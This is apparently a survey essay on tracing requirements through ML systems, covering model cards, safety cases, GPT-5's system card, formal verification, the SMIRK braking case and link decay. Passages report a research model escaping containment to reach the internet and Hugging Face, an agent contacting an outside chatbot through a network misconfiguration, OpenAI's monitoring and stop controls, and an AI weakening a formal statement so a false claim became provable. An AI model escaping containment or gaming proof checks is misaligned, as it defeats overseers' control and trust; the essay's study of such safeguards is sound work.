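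All ten cards had information about the quality of the data, the training or the results. None explained how developers traced the sources of their training data or logged changes to the model, beyond giving version numbers and dates. None explained how developers had looked for bias, and only one reported an audit. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards mainly as a way to advertise their models. The sample is small, and typical cards may well be worse, because the researchers chose half of the ten from cards that others had praised.

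These requirements apply to the document rather than the model, so the bank could explain its bias tests in full and still breach requirement 12. A longer template would give an auditor more statements to check but would not ensure that they are true.

Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, worked in the opposite direction and tried to turn the text of model cards into requirements. This could help a team that builds a product around someone else's model and has little information about it beyond the card. The researchers chose ten model cards and ten datasheets, which are similar documents for datasets, and deliberately looked for good examples. On average, 83% of the sentences in the cards and 88% in the datasheets contained information relevant to requirements, such as a purpose, capability, limitation or performance measure.

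The researchers then rewrote these sentences in three standard formats. EARS uses fixed patterns such as "When X happens, the system shall do Y". Rupp's template has similar patterns but also allows "should" and "may". Volere is a form with fields such as the reason for a requirement, how to test it and what it depends on.

Technical facts were easy to rewrite as requirements, but doubts and limitations were harder. For example, one card gave the size of the images that a smaller version of a face detector accepts, and this became a requirement that the model "shall accept" images of that size. The creators of one dataset believed that it was more representative than others, but EARS states everything with "shall", so the doubt was lost. Another card mentioned that developers had tested the model only in English, which did not fit naturally into either EARS or Rupp's template. Depending on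 the document, EARS captured between 37% and 79% of the relevant sentences, and Rupp's template between 41% and 80%. Volere captured all of them, but only because it has room for "external factors" such as risks and assumptions. In the model cards, between 27% and 77% of the relevant information was recorded as external factors instead of requirements.

A deeper problem with using this method for an audit is that it turns a model card's description of what a model does into a requirement for what it must do. If the bank rewrote its own sentence as "the gap shall be no more than 2.1 points", model 31 would pass automatically, and the auditor would never learn that the agreed limit was 3. The method seems more useful to a buyer, who can compare the rewritten sentences with their own needs. An auditor could also use the sentences as a list of claims to test, as long as the standard for passing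 comes from another source.

### Cards written by language models

Writing a good model card takes time, which is one reason so many lack detail, so several groups have tried to generate cards automatically. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), which introduces a large benchmark for this task, an earlier system called CardGen produced more complete documentation by retrieving information from model repositories and papers.

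Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, removed the existing cards from 48 popular Hugging Face models and gave the remaining files to Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with any paper about the model. They told it to cite a file for each piece of information, as supporters of this view want, and to write "Insufficient information" where it found none.

Other language models then helped to judge whether each section agreed with its sources. The check found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had an average of 1.4 faulty sections each, out of 34. In about 60% of the faulty sections, a statement didn't match the file it cited, for instance because it gave the wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% contained guesses, such as inferring from a model's name that it specialized in a certain language.

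These figures could be too favourable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main judges of its own cards, and the researchers did not check by hand whether the sections marked as wrong really were wrong. The judges also saw only the files the cards cited, so they couldn't notice contrary evidence elsewhere. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Some of the errors were useful. The generated card for the speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 listed 80 input frequency channels and cited the paper, but a settings file in the repository listed 128. An auditor would want to know about this conflict and might easily miss it in a card without citations.

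However, most of the content came from papers rather than code. When Toma and colleagues removed the papers, which existed for 26 of the models, many sections became empty. Removing the settings files made little difference. A citation to a paper leads an auditor to more of the developer's own writing, not to a test the auditor can run. Results for combinations of groups were missing from 41 of the 48 generated cards and from 44 of the originals, and a language model can't report results that nobody measured or published.

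Copying figures into the card is safer than generating text for them. Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, can put evaluation results from a pipeline into a card, although Bhat and colleagues found only one GitHub repository that used it for this. The bank could copy the 2.1 points from run 213 and print the run number beside the figure. Neither copying nor generating text would reliably supply the most important caveat, that the figure describes past borrowers and not all applicants. That fact may not be in any file, so someone who knows how the bank collected its data has to write it down.

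## Arguing from requirements to evidence

Suppose the bank has followed all of this advice, so the sentence in its model card links to run 213, which links to model 31, `evaluate.py` and requirement 12. An auditor can follow every link and still not know whether the model meets the requirement, because the confidence interval for the gap runs up to 4.1 points. The links don't record why the evidence should convince anyone, or how much more evidence the bank would need.

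Engineers in fields like nuclear power therefore spell out the reasoning in an assurance case, which they call a safety case if the requirement concerns safety. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) cites Bishop and Bloomfield's definition, under which a safety case must show that a system is adequately safe "for a given application in a given environment". Another bank that bought model 31 would need its own argument, even with identical weights, because its applicants might be quite different.

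### Conclusion, strategy and evidence

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed arguments by separating the facts someone offers from the warrant, which is the reason for thinking that those facts support the claim. A trace link has no place for a warrant. Thomas Polacsek based a simple drawing on Toulmin's analysis in 2016, the justification diagram, which has boxes for a conclusion, the strategies that support it and the evidence for each strategy. For requirement 12, the smallest possible diagram has three boxes:

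- Conclusion: model 31 keeps the gap in wrong refusals within 3 points.
- Strategy: compare the two rates on loans that the team kept out of training.
- Evidence: run 213 found 11.2% for borrowers over 60 and 9.1% for everyone else.

Without run 213, the strategy would have no supporting evidence and the conclusion would not follow. An auditor would also ask what else must be true for this comparison to be conclusive. Each answer becomes a smaller conclusion with its own strategy and evidence. The checks in this fuller version are invented.

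| Smaller conclusion | Strategy | Evidence | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is within 3 points for borrowers like those tested | Calculate a 95% confidence interval | 0.1 to 4.1 points | No |
| `evaluate.py` computes the rate in requirement 12 | Work out the rate by hand for 50 loans | The two results match | Yes |
| The birth dates are right | Compare a sample with identity documents | 2 errors in 500 | Yes |
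| The bank uses the model it tested | Compare the hashes | Both are `a83f16` | Yes |
| Past borrowers resemble applicants | None | None | No |

The main conclusion needs all five, so the auditor can't accept it, even though no trace link is missing. The bank can also use the table to decide what to do next. If the two rates stayed the same, the bank would need about 8,400 older borrowers who repaid, instead of 1,000, to bring the top of the interval down to 3 points. The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because the bank might have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse and see how many repay, which could be expensive.

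### The GPT-5 system card

Khuu and colleagues applied this approach to the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025, to find out which requirements the card addressed and how well OpenAI supported them. The card has about 60 pages, whereas the one for GPT-3 in 2020 had a single page.

Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, looked for claims that the model had or lacked some capability, or that OpenAI had reduced a threat. For example, OpenAI said it had reduced leaks of personal information by filtering the training data better. A third expert, in requirements and safety-critical systems, then went through the findings with them. The group settled on 74 claims after about 10 hours of meetings over three weeks.

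The card has no list of requirements, so the researchers inferred them by asking what requirement each claim would help to satisfy. They merged similar answers, which left 22 requirements. They also had to decide what ambiguous words meant. For example, the card defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, so they did not count a test of social bias as evidence about deception.

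| Inferred requirement for GPT-5 | Claims |
|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability | 29 |
| Safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | 14 |
| Less deception than earlier models | 8 |
| Fewer hallucinations than earlier models | 4 |
| Support for many languages | 1 |
| Fairness | 1 |

Of all the claims, 39% supported the requirement on chemical and biological capability, and 23 of those 29 claims supported no other requirement. An auditor can use the number of claims to see where OpenAI gave little support, but it is only a rough guide to the strength of an argument, since one careful experiment can be worth more than 20 vague statements. Only two of the 22 requirements clearly applied before deployment, and both concerned training data.

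Seven of the claims each supported the same eight requirements, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and protection of personal information. If OpenAI withdrew one of these claims, an auditor would have to recheck all eight requirements.

One requirement, to continue research into users' emotional dependence on GPT-5, was too vague to test. It describes a plan for OpenAI rather than a property of the model.

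The diagram for "GPT-5 shall be fair" is as small as the first one for the bank. Its conclusion is that GPT-5 is fair, its strategy is to benchmark the model's biases, and its evidence is the result on BBQ, a hand-written set of questions about social biases. The card doesn't define fairness or specify which groups it covers. Khuu and colleagues note that other researchers had to add questions to BBQ to cover biases specific to Korea.

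This diagram has no empty boxes, so software that looked only for missing evidence would accept it. The diagram is useful because it states the strategy explicitly, so an auditor can ask why one set of questions should establish that a system with so many uses is fair.

The researchers drew a much larger diagram for chemical and biological capability and split it into two branches. OpenAI's card discusses both under one heading, but the support for them was uneven. The chemical branch relied on one assessment against a threshold and on the claim that safeguards work. The biological branch relied on the same safeguards and on three further strategies about how much the model could help people with biology. Half the evidence for the requirement was about safeguards, so if they failed, the chemical branch would have little support left. A reader of the card could easily miss this among 29 claims,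 which is a good reason to draw the diagram.

The biological branch may be weaker than it looks. One of its strategies is to evaluate how much the model helps experts, but the evidence listed under it is that OpenAI has a specific model for trusted expert users. This evidence concerns access and doesn't include an evaluation result.

Outsiders can't check some of the other evidence. The card doesn't name the "12 independent PhD experts" it mentions or explain why they are unnamed, and OpenAI keeps much of the sensitive benchmark content and the evaluation code confidential. Secrecy can be reasonable when the questions might help someone make a weapon, but an auditor would then need private access.

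The study's main weakness is that the researchers inferred the requirements from the claims. Every requirement therefore has at least one claim, and the method can't find a requirement that is missing from the card entirely. Nine of the 22 requirements are only that GPT-5 match or beat earlier models, which may reflect how OpenAI reports its results rather than what it requires internally. Another is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a potential danger, so it presumably wanted to limit it.

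Khuu and colleagues studied only one card in this depth and did not interview the people who wrote it, though they suggest doing so. Their earlier look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave consistent results, but OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5 and may now document them differently.

### Proof for ordinary code

For ordinary software, the strongest argument that code meets a requirement is a mathematical proof. Someone states the requirement in a formal language, and a computer checks every step of the proof that the code satisfies it. Such a proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested.

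Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much work for most projects. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Proving that the code does exactly what its specification requires took years of expert work.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and used its own model, Claude, to write the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

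OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes Anthropic's technique for formally verifying existing software with AI. Software converted each existing fuzz test into a formal specification. Claude then had to prove that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

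Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, warn that a proof may concern a simplified model that differs from the real program. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by working on the compiled instructions that a processor runs. Their proofs covered programs for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, a far more widely used design.

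Most of the bank's requirements need more than a proof that a program never crashes. For requirement 17, the bank would have to prove that no application more than six years old remains after `delete_old` runs. It would first have to decide whether the six years start with the application or with the decision. Once that is settled, the requirement is a precise statement about code, and Claude could probably prove it.

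Proving the software correct would not establish requirement 12. The bank could prove that its software applies model 31's weights correctly to every application, but the same proof would hold if the weights were random numbers. The requirement concerns people who would have repaid, and the bank trained a model because nobody could write down a rule for who repays. The bank could prove a narrower property, such as that changing only an applicant's age never changes the decision, but the gap could still exceed 3 points because income and postcode vary with age. Even the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency brake that uses a trained model to detect pedestrians, relies on tests of that model.

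### Safety cases at OpenAI

An assurance case for learned behaviour therefore has to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and propose safety cases as one way to do so.

OpenAI took up the idea after a research model escaped from its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make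 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards at each stage from training to public release. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), each review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

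A safety case would have to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. When staff later use the model, it runs outside that containment and can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. Evidence that the containment works is then of little use, so OpenAI has to rely more on tests of how the model behaves.

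An outsider could draw part of the argument for the research stage. Its conclusion would be that a model in training can't cause harm over the internet. One strategy is to put several barriers between the model and the internet, with evidence from tests in which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through them. Another strategy is to stop any model that gets out.

An incident on 20 September is relevant to both strategies. An agent in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

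OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would not have helped much in September, when most of the delay came between the first check and the decision to stop. More relevantly, the system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A safety case that listed only the barriers would have left out this second line of defence, and reviewers would have had no reason to ask how long stopping a model takes.

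### Tidy arguments and outside challenge

A neat diagram can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The people who write an assurance case usually want to release the system, so they may look harder for support than for problems, or adjust the conclusion to fit the evidence.

Even a valid formal proof may not show that a requirement is met, because translating the requirement into a formal statement can change its meaning. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45, since $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 3^x$. The system added the condition that $x$ is a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. A proof checker would accept the result. Tolmach and Klaus note that an AI agent rewarded for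 completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement like this, and a team with a launch date has a similar incentive.

The bank could make the same mistake without any algebra. If `evaluate.py` reported a gap of zero whenever one age group was empty, a model tested only on borrowers under 50 would pass.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that someone independent should look for flaws in the argument. A reviewer can ask what would make each strategy fail, which is much easier when the strategies are written down than when they are scattered through a 60-page card. Polacsek's diagram has no box for objections, although Toulmin's analysis includes them, so the reviewer would have to record them separately.

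In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. A safety case for a new model would depend on evidence about all three. The outside assessors work in a secure environment on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI set up this pilot itself, so its value will depend partly on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

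The bank team that trained model 31 could have left the last row out of its table, and the diagram would still have looked complete. A reviewer who had no part in the work would be more likely to ask how anyone knows what the rejected applicants would have done.

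## Can a requirement be traced into a trained model?

The bank can link requirement 12 to the line in its training script that counts each error on an older borrower 1.5 times, and to run 213, which measured the gap. But model 31 decides who gets a loan, and nobody wrote its weights to meet any requirement.

Training sets the weights in many small steps. In a common method, each step changes weight $\theta_k$ like this:

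$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_k}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on borrower $i$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $a_i$ is 1.5 for borrowers over 60 and 1 for everyone else. The sum covers all the borrowers used in that step, so the factor of 1.5 slightly changes almost every weight. Each weight also reflects the bank's general aim of predicting defaults. An auditor can read `weight_errors`, but model 31 may have no separate part that treats older applicants equally.

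In the proceedings from Antoniol and colleagues, Borg, Englund and Durán raised this problem for self-driving cars. They asked whether a requirement to stop for pedestrians should be linked to specific parts of the neural network that recognizes them, or to training examples, such as a million pictures of people crossing roads. They also suggested linking it to a "safety cage" around the network, which checks the network's inputs or outputs and can overrule it.

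### Training data in place of low-level requirements

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing requirements mostly to the training data. They argue that for a task that needs a neural network, engineers generally can't write DO-178C's low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. If engineers could specify "recognize a pedestrian" in that much detail, they could program it by hand, but decades of hand-programmed computer vision produced worse results than neural networks did.

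Aravantinos and Diehl therefore replace the low-level requirements with what the training software needs to produce the network: the training data, the network's architecture (how its layers fit together) and the learning settings. These settings include the measure of error, the random seed and the versions of the software and hardware.

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and software design | Training data, architecture and learning settings |
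| Source code | Code for the architecture, plus the weights |
| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test data |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |

Aravantinos and Diehl consider how to link training data to the requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". If every picture in the dataset shows a city, a team could link them all to this requirement, but those links would not explain why any particular picture is there. They propose adding a domain coverage model, which divides "urban context" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. The team links each picture to a part, and each part to the requirement. If no picture is linked to roundabouts, the dataset has a gap. Drawing up the parts can also expose disagreements, such as whether a stretch of highway inside the city limits counts as urban.

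The right size for a part is hard to judge. If thousands of pictures share one part, the links explain little, but if the parts are tiny, the team will never find pictures for all of them. Aravantinos and Diehl don't give any numbers for the size, and they accept that a team may have to write or revise the parts after collecting the data. This is practical, but it also lets a team define the parts to fit the pictures it already has.

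At the bank, a domain coverage model might group applicants by age and by whether the bank's earlier rules would have refused them. The groups for refused applicants would be empty, because dataset version 7 contains only people who got a loan. The bank would notice this selection bias before training the model rather than during an audit.

A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirement. The criticism is fair because a network can train on plenty of roundabouts and still miss obstacles at them. Only a test can show whether it misses them, although a team could use the parts of the domain coverage model to organize the test and report results for roundabouts separately.

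### Linking each version to the one before

The architecture and settings need a different kind of link, because developers find them largely by trial and error. Aravantinos and Diehl considered having software link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They rejected this because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron (a unit that combines several inputs into one number), so a reviewer would learn nothing from the links.

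They propose linking the engineers' decisions instead. The team first defines one metric for what counts as a better network. Under this metric, a network might be acceptable if it mistakes a car for a pedestrian, but not if it mistakes a pedestrian for a car. The team then links each new version of the network to the previous version and its score, and records the reason for the change. If the team later changes the metric, it has to recheck the whole chain.

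Such a record could answer the auditor's question about the factor of 1.5. Suppose model 30 counted all errors equally and had a gap of 3.9 points, and an engineer then introduced the factor to reduce it. The entry for model 31 would record why the factor was added and some evidence that it worked. The bank would still need to repeat both training runs with several random seeds, because the gap might have fallen by chance. It would also have to combine the gap and the accuracy of its default predictions into one metric, or engineers could justify any change by pointing to whichever had improved.

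Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that developers can cheat by presenting their last attempt as their first. One remedy is to require developers to start from an approved list of simple networks and add, for example, one layer at a time. However, some networks improve only after developers add several layers, so this rule could block good designs. Automatically logging every training run seems a better safeguard, although a team could still experiment elsewhere. The full history might also reveal trade secrets to the company's partners.

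### Rules for aircraft

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel take a different route in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They conclude that a neural network can't meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, because nobody can match its weights to the functions they carry out. They then look for a way to certify one anyway:

1. The developers write ordinary requirements for what the network must do, and train it before the software team starts work.
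2. The software team receives the trained network and treats it as a set of low-level requirements. This is reasonable because a network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can write code directly from it.
3. The team tests the finished program against the original requirements.

DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so the problem of tracing a neural network back to the requirements it should meet arises only at Level C and above. Structural coverage, the standard's other safeguard, is also weak for neural networks, because a single random input can run all of a network's code and reach 100% coverage without exposing any unwanted behaviour.

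Regulators ask for less from a Level D network than from a Level A one because a fault would have smaller consequences, but the Level D network is no easier to trace. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one such case. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a method for showing that it complies with the rules. The network is presumably easy to check because it replaces a slower conventional algorithm that can supply the right answers, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such algorithm to be checked against.

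A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard that goes up to Level C. In its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee accepts that the detailed design a machine produces is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and will exclude models that keep learning in service. After its first ballot, the committee had about 1,800 comments to deal with and hoped to publish in June 2026. In October, its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

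Regulators disagree about what should replace the missing links. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants developers to trace the data and the learning process so that an auditor can follow a model from raw data through training to the version on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about the draft standard's emphasis on process. The FAA wants requirements for the deployed model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and evidence that the model meets them.

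The bank would need both approaches. The European one would lead an auditor to version 7 and its missing applicants, which no test on version 7 could reveal. The FAA's would lead the auditor to the 2.1-point gap, which nobody could work out from the training record.

### A complete chain for a simulated car

ISO's document for carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support an argument that a vehicle is safe enough. According to slides from the software company Jama Software (2025), developers should justify AI safety requirements and trace them to the safety requirements, assumptions, scenarios and causes of harm behind them. Ansys, another software company, lists traceability among the document's desirable properties for datasets. Neither kind of link is stored in the model's weights. ISO plans to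 replace the document with a series. ISS's *ISO/AWI 8800-2*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, dates the start of work on the general requirements to October 2026. Later parts will cover specific methods such as machine learning.

The most complete published example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), is older than either document. The team built an emergency brake for a simulated car and released its requirements, data, code and tests. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A safety cage then rejects images that look too different from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

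Here is the chain for unnecessary braking.

| Artifact | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Machine-learning requirement | Reject false detections that don't resemble the training data |
| Performance requirement | False detections in at most 0.1% of pictures within 80 metres |
| Data requirements | Seven, including that other objects must be of types that could appear on the road |
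| Data | 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders |
| Code | The pedestrian detector and the safety cage |
| Test by separate engineers | 0.21% for the detector alone, 0.015% with the safety cage |

The neural network does not meet the performance requirement on its own, so linking the requirement only to the network would be misleading. The traceability chain also has to include the cage.

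The cage also affects a different requirement, which limits missed pedestrians to 7% of pictures within 50 metres. Adding the cage raised this rate from 0.18% to 3.2%. The average is still within the limit, but the misses were very unevenly spread across the three simulated people in the test. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of a male construction worker, 203 of a child and 13 of a woman in business clothes. If the worker and the woman appear in equally many pictures, as the scripts imply, the system missed the worker in roughly 9% of the pictures of him within 50 metres, which is over the limit.

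Borg and colleagues describe children as the most difficult group and show that the system meets its limits for them. They don't discuss the construction worker, even though another requirement is that the system recognize pedestrians whatever they look like. The cause is probably in the training data, which includes only three of the eight simulated people, none of them in work clothes. They kept the other five for testing so that the network would face unfamiliar people. The requirement about appearance is linked to a data requirement that the dataset include every type of pedestrian, and the full dataset does. A link to the training set alone would have exposed the gap.

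The requirements table also omits one of the 20 data requirements, the one that calls for both positive and negative examples. The researchers say they included that requirement mainly to match earlier work and to answer assessors' questions in advance. Yet their experiments showed that pictures of cylinders were essential for teaching the network to distinguish people from simple shapes. This result is better evidence than an ordinary trace link because it shows that the data affected the network's behaviour.

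In the final tests, the simulated car braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios and never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began with the person 15 or 20 metres away. The requirement specifies when to brake, so the system met it even in those two cases.

SMIRK exists only in a simulator, with clear daylight, a country road and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 types of artifact. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the links showing who had contributed what.

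### Reading the weights

Research on interpretability suggests that people can interpret weights to some extent, although Aravantinos and Diehl, Dmitriev and colleagues, and Bezzecchi and colleagues all assume they can't. In networks that recognize images, researchers have found single neurons that respond to one understandable thing, such as a curve. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' outputs as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. In language models, many of these features are understandable too.

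If the same holds for the network under audit, an auditor could learn what many of its neurons or features respond to. That is useful, but it is less than tracing a requirement to the weights. If an auditor found neurons in SMIRK's detector that respond to legs, they would probably help it recognize pedestrians, so it would make sense to link them to the requirement to recognize pedestrians. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether the detector makes false detections in 0.1% of pictures or 0.4%, because that depends on how thousands of neurons work together across many pictures.

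Requirement 12 is even harder to trace because it compares error rates across two groups of people, and no neuron represents an error rate. Model 31 could have a fully understandable neuron for income and still breach the limit, because income predicts repayment less accurately for pensioners than for people with jobs.

Readable neurons could be more useful for tracing backwards, which is how an auditor would find `add_postcode` in ordinary code. An auditor might find a neuron that estimates an applicant's ethnicity from postcode and surname, although the bank never asked for one. The auditor could then set that neuron's output to zero, run the test borrowers through the model again and see whether any decisions change. The bank would have to explain any changes. Finding no changes would be weaker evidence that the model ignores ethnicity, because it may still get the same information from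 other neurons.

### General-purpose models

Links from requirements to training data work best when the task is narrow. SMIRK's developers could list every kind of pedestrian, distance and angle in their simulated world. Nobody can draw up a similar list for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

The existing methods also leave out much of how companies build such models. Aravantinos and Diehl exclude reinforcement learning, as will the first edition of the aviation standard. They add that when a team adapts a network trained for another purpose, their traceability links can't cover the earlier training because it has no connection to the final task. Most products based on language models use networks adapted in this way.

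A developer can still make some of the links. If a chatbot must refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, the developer can link this requirement to the examples of refusals used late in training, to the tests, and to the filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. The filters serve as a safety cage, and OpenAI relied heavily on such safeguards in its argument about GPT-5. But the model learned its biology from a vast amount of general text, and the developer would struggle to say which documents were responsible, whereas a developer working on SMIRK can go back to the script that generated each picture.

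Interpretability may matter more for general-purpose models than for a pedestrian detector, because the training data of general-purpose models is harder to link to requirements and researchers have already found understandable features in language models. For now, a developer can trace a requirement to the artifacts around a model's weights, but can only suggest which neurons might be involved.

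### How to test a link

Experiments could show whether an auditor should trust links to data or weights. For a link to training data, researchers can remove the linked examples, retrain the model and check whether the required behaviour gets worse. This is practical for a small model like the bank's, but repeating it for every requirement on a large language model would be far too expensive.

Researchers can test a link between a requirement and specific neurons by switching those neurons off. If the link is correct, the required behaviour should fail while the model's other abilities remain intact. If everything gets worse, the link is too broad to be useful, and if nothing changes, the link is probably wrong.

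A harder test would compare two groups of auditors. Researchers could prepare several models, some of which breach a requirement only in conditions that the ordinary tests leave out. Both groups would get the data records and test results, and one would also get tools for reading the neurons. If that group were better at picking out the faulty models, the test would show that tracing requirements into the weights is useful. With SMIRK, researchers could check whether an auditor can tell from its networks that work clothes will cause trouble, before anyone tests the system on the construction worker.

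## Do links stay correct as code, models and documents change?

Suppose the bank retrains its loan model in September 2026 on version 8 of its data, which adds the past year's loans. The pipeline produces model 32, and the bank starts using it the same day. Nobody reruns `evaluate.py` or edits the model card, which still gives model 31's gap of 2.1 percentage points. Model 32's gap could be 1 point or 4.

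| Link | After the retraining | What would catch the problem |
|---|---|---|
| `weight_errors` implements requirement 12 | Still true | |
| Run 213 measured model 31 | Still true, but the bank no longer uses model 31 | Comparing the hash in run 213 with the hash of the model in use |
| Run 213 shows that the model in use meets requirement 12 | False | A release check that demands a result for model 32 |
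| The card's 2.1 points describe the model in use | Unsupported | A mark on the sentence whenever the model changes |
| The model in use learned from version 7 | False | Copying the data version from the new lineage record |
| The head of credit risk approved the model in use | False | A release check that compares the approval's hash |

Requirement 12, `evaluate.py` and the card are all unchanged, so a tool that checks only those three files for changes would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, at least one link has to lead to the trained model itself.

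### Evidence of decay

In the proceedings from Antoniol and colleagues, Rahimi and Cleland-Huang warn that changes to code and requirements often invalidate links, and that outdated links invalidate the safety cases that rely on them. The largest measurements of link decay are of web addresses, a simpler kind of link.

Hata, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments*, found that almost 10% of the links were dead. Developers rarely updated links, even though many of the linked pages changed. In a sample of links to sites that appeared only once in the data, 37% were dead, compared with 7% for the most commonly linked sites. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023), in *18 Million Links in Commit Messages*, studied links in the notes that programmers write when they save a change, and found that about 70% of the distinct addresses no longer worked. The most common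 dead addresses belonged to servers for Subversion, an older version-control system, so much of that figure is probably due to projects moving to Git.

A reader who clicks a dead link notices the problem, but the link from the bank's card to run 213 still opens and leads to a genuine result, so the reader has no reason to doubt it.

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) studies a problem closer to the bank's, in the files where developers give AI coding tools standing instructions about a project. In 23% of 356 repositories, these files appeared to mention code that no longer existed, though the median affected repository had only one such mention. The true share could be lower, because 36% of the 50 flagged mentions the researchers inspected were false alarms or ambiguous. It could also be higher, because their method missed any mention added after the file's first version.

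For machine learning, Nirujan and colleagues describe "code–document drift", in which documents no longer match the deployed system. They attribute it partly to teams writing documents by hand after development, while the data, code and settings keep changing. Their review doesn't measure how common drift is.

### Suspect links

*Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (2024) defines trace link maintenance as keeping links up to date and consistent. Some changes are awkward to handle, such as when the bank splits a requirement in two and somebody has to decide which links belong to each half. Early tools such as TraceMaintainer detected certain kinds of edit and updated links by rule. According to *Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification* (2018), such tools often didn't handle newly created artifacts, so they could easily have missed a new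 function like `add_postcode`.

Many commercial tools mark a link as suspect when an artifact changes and leave people to judge whether the link is still valid. In IBM's *Link validity*, a new link starts as suspect, and a person marks it valid or invalid after reading both artifacts. If someone later changes the content of either artifact, the link becomes suspect again.

IBM gives an example with one system requirement, the two stakeholder requirements it elaborates and its two tests:

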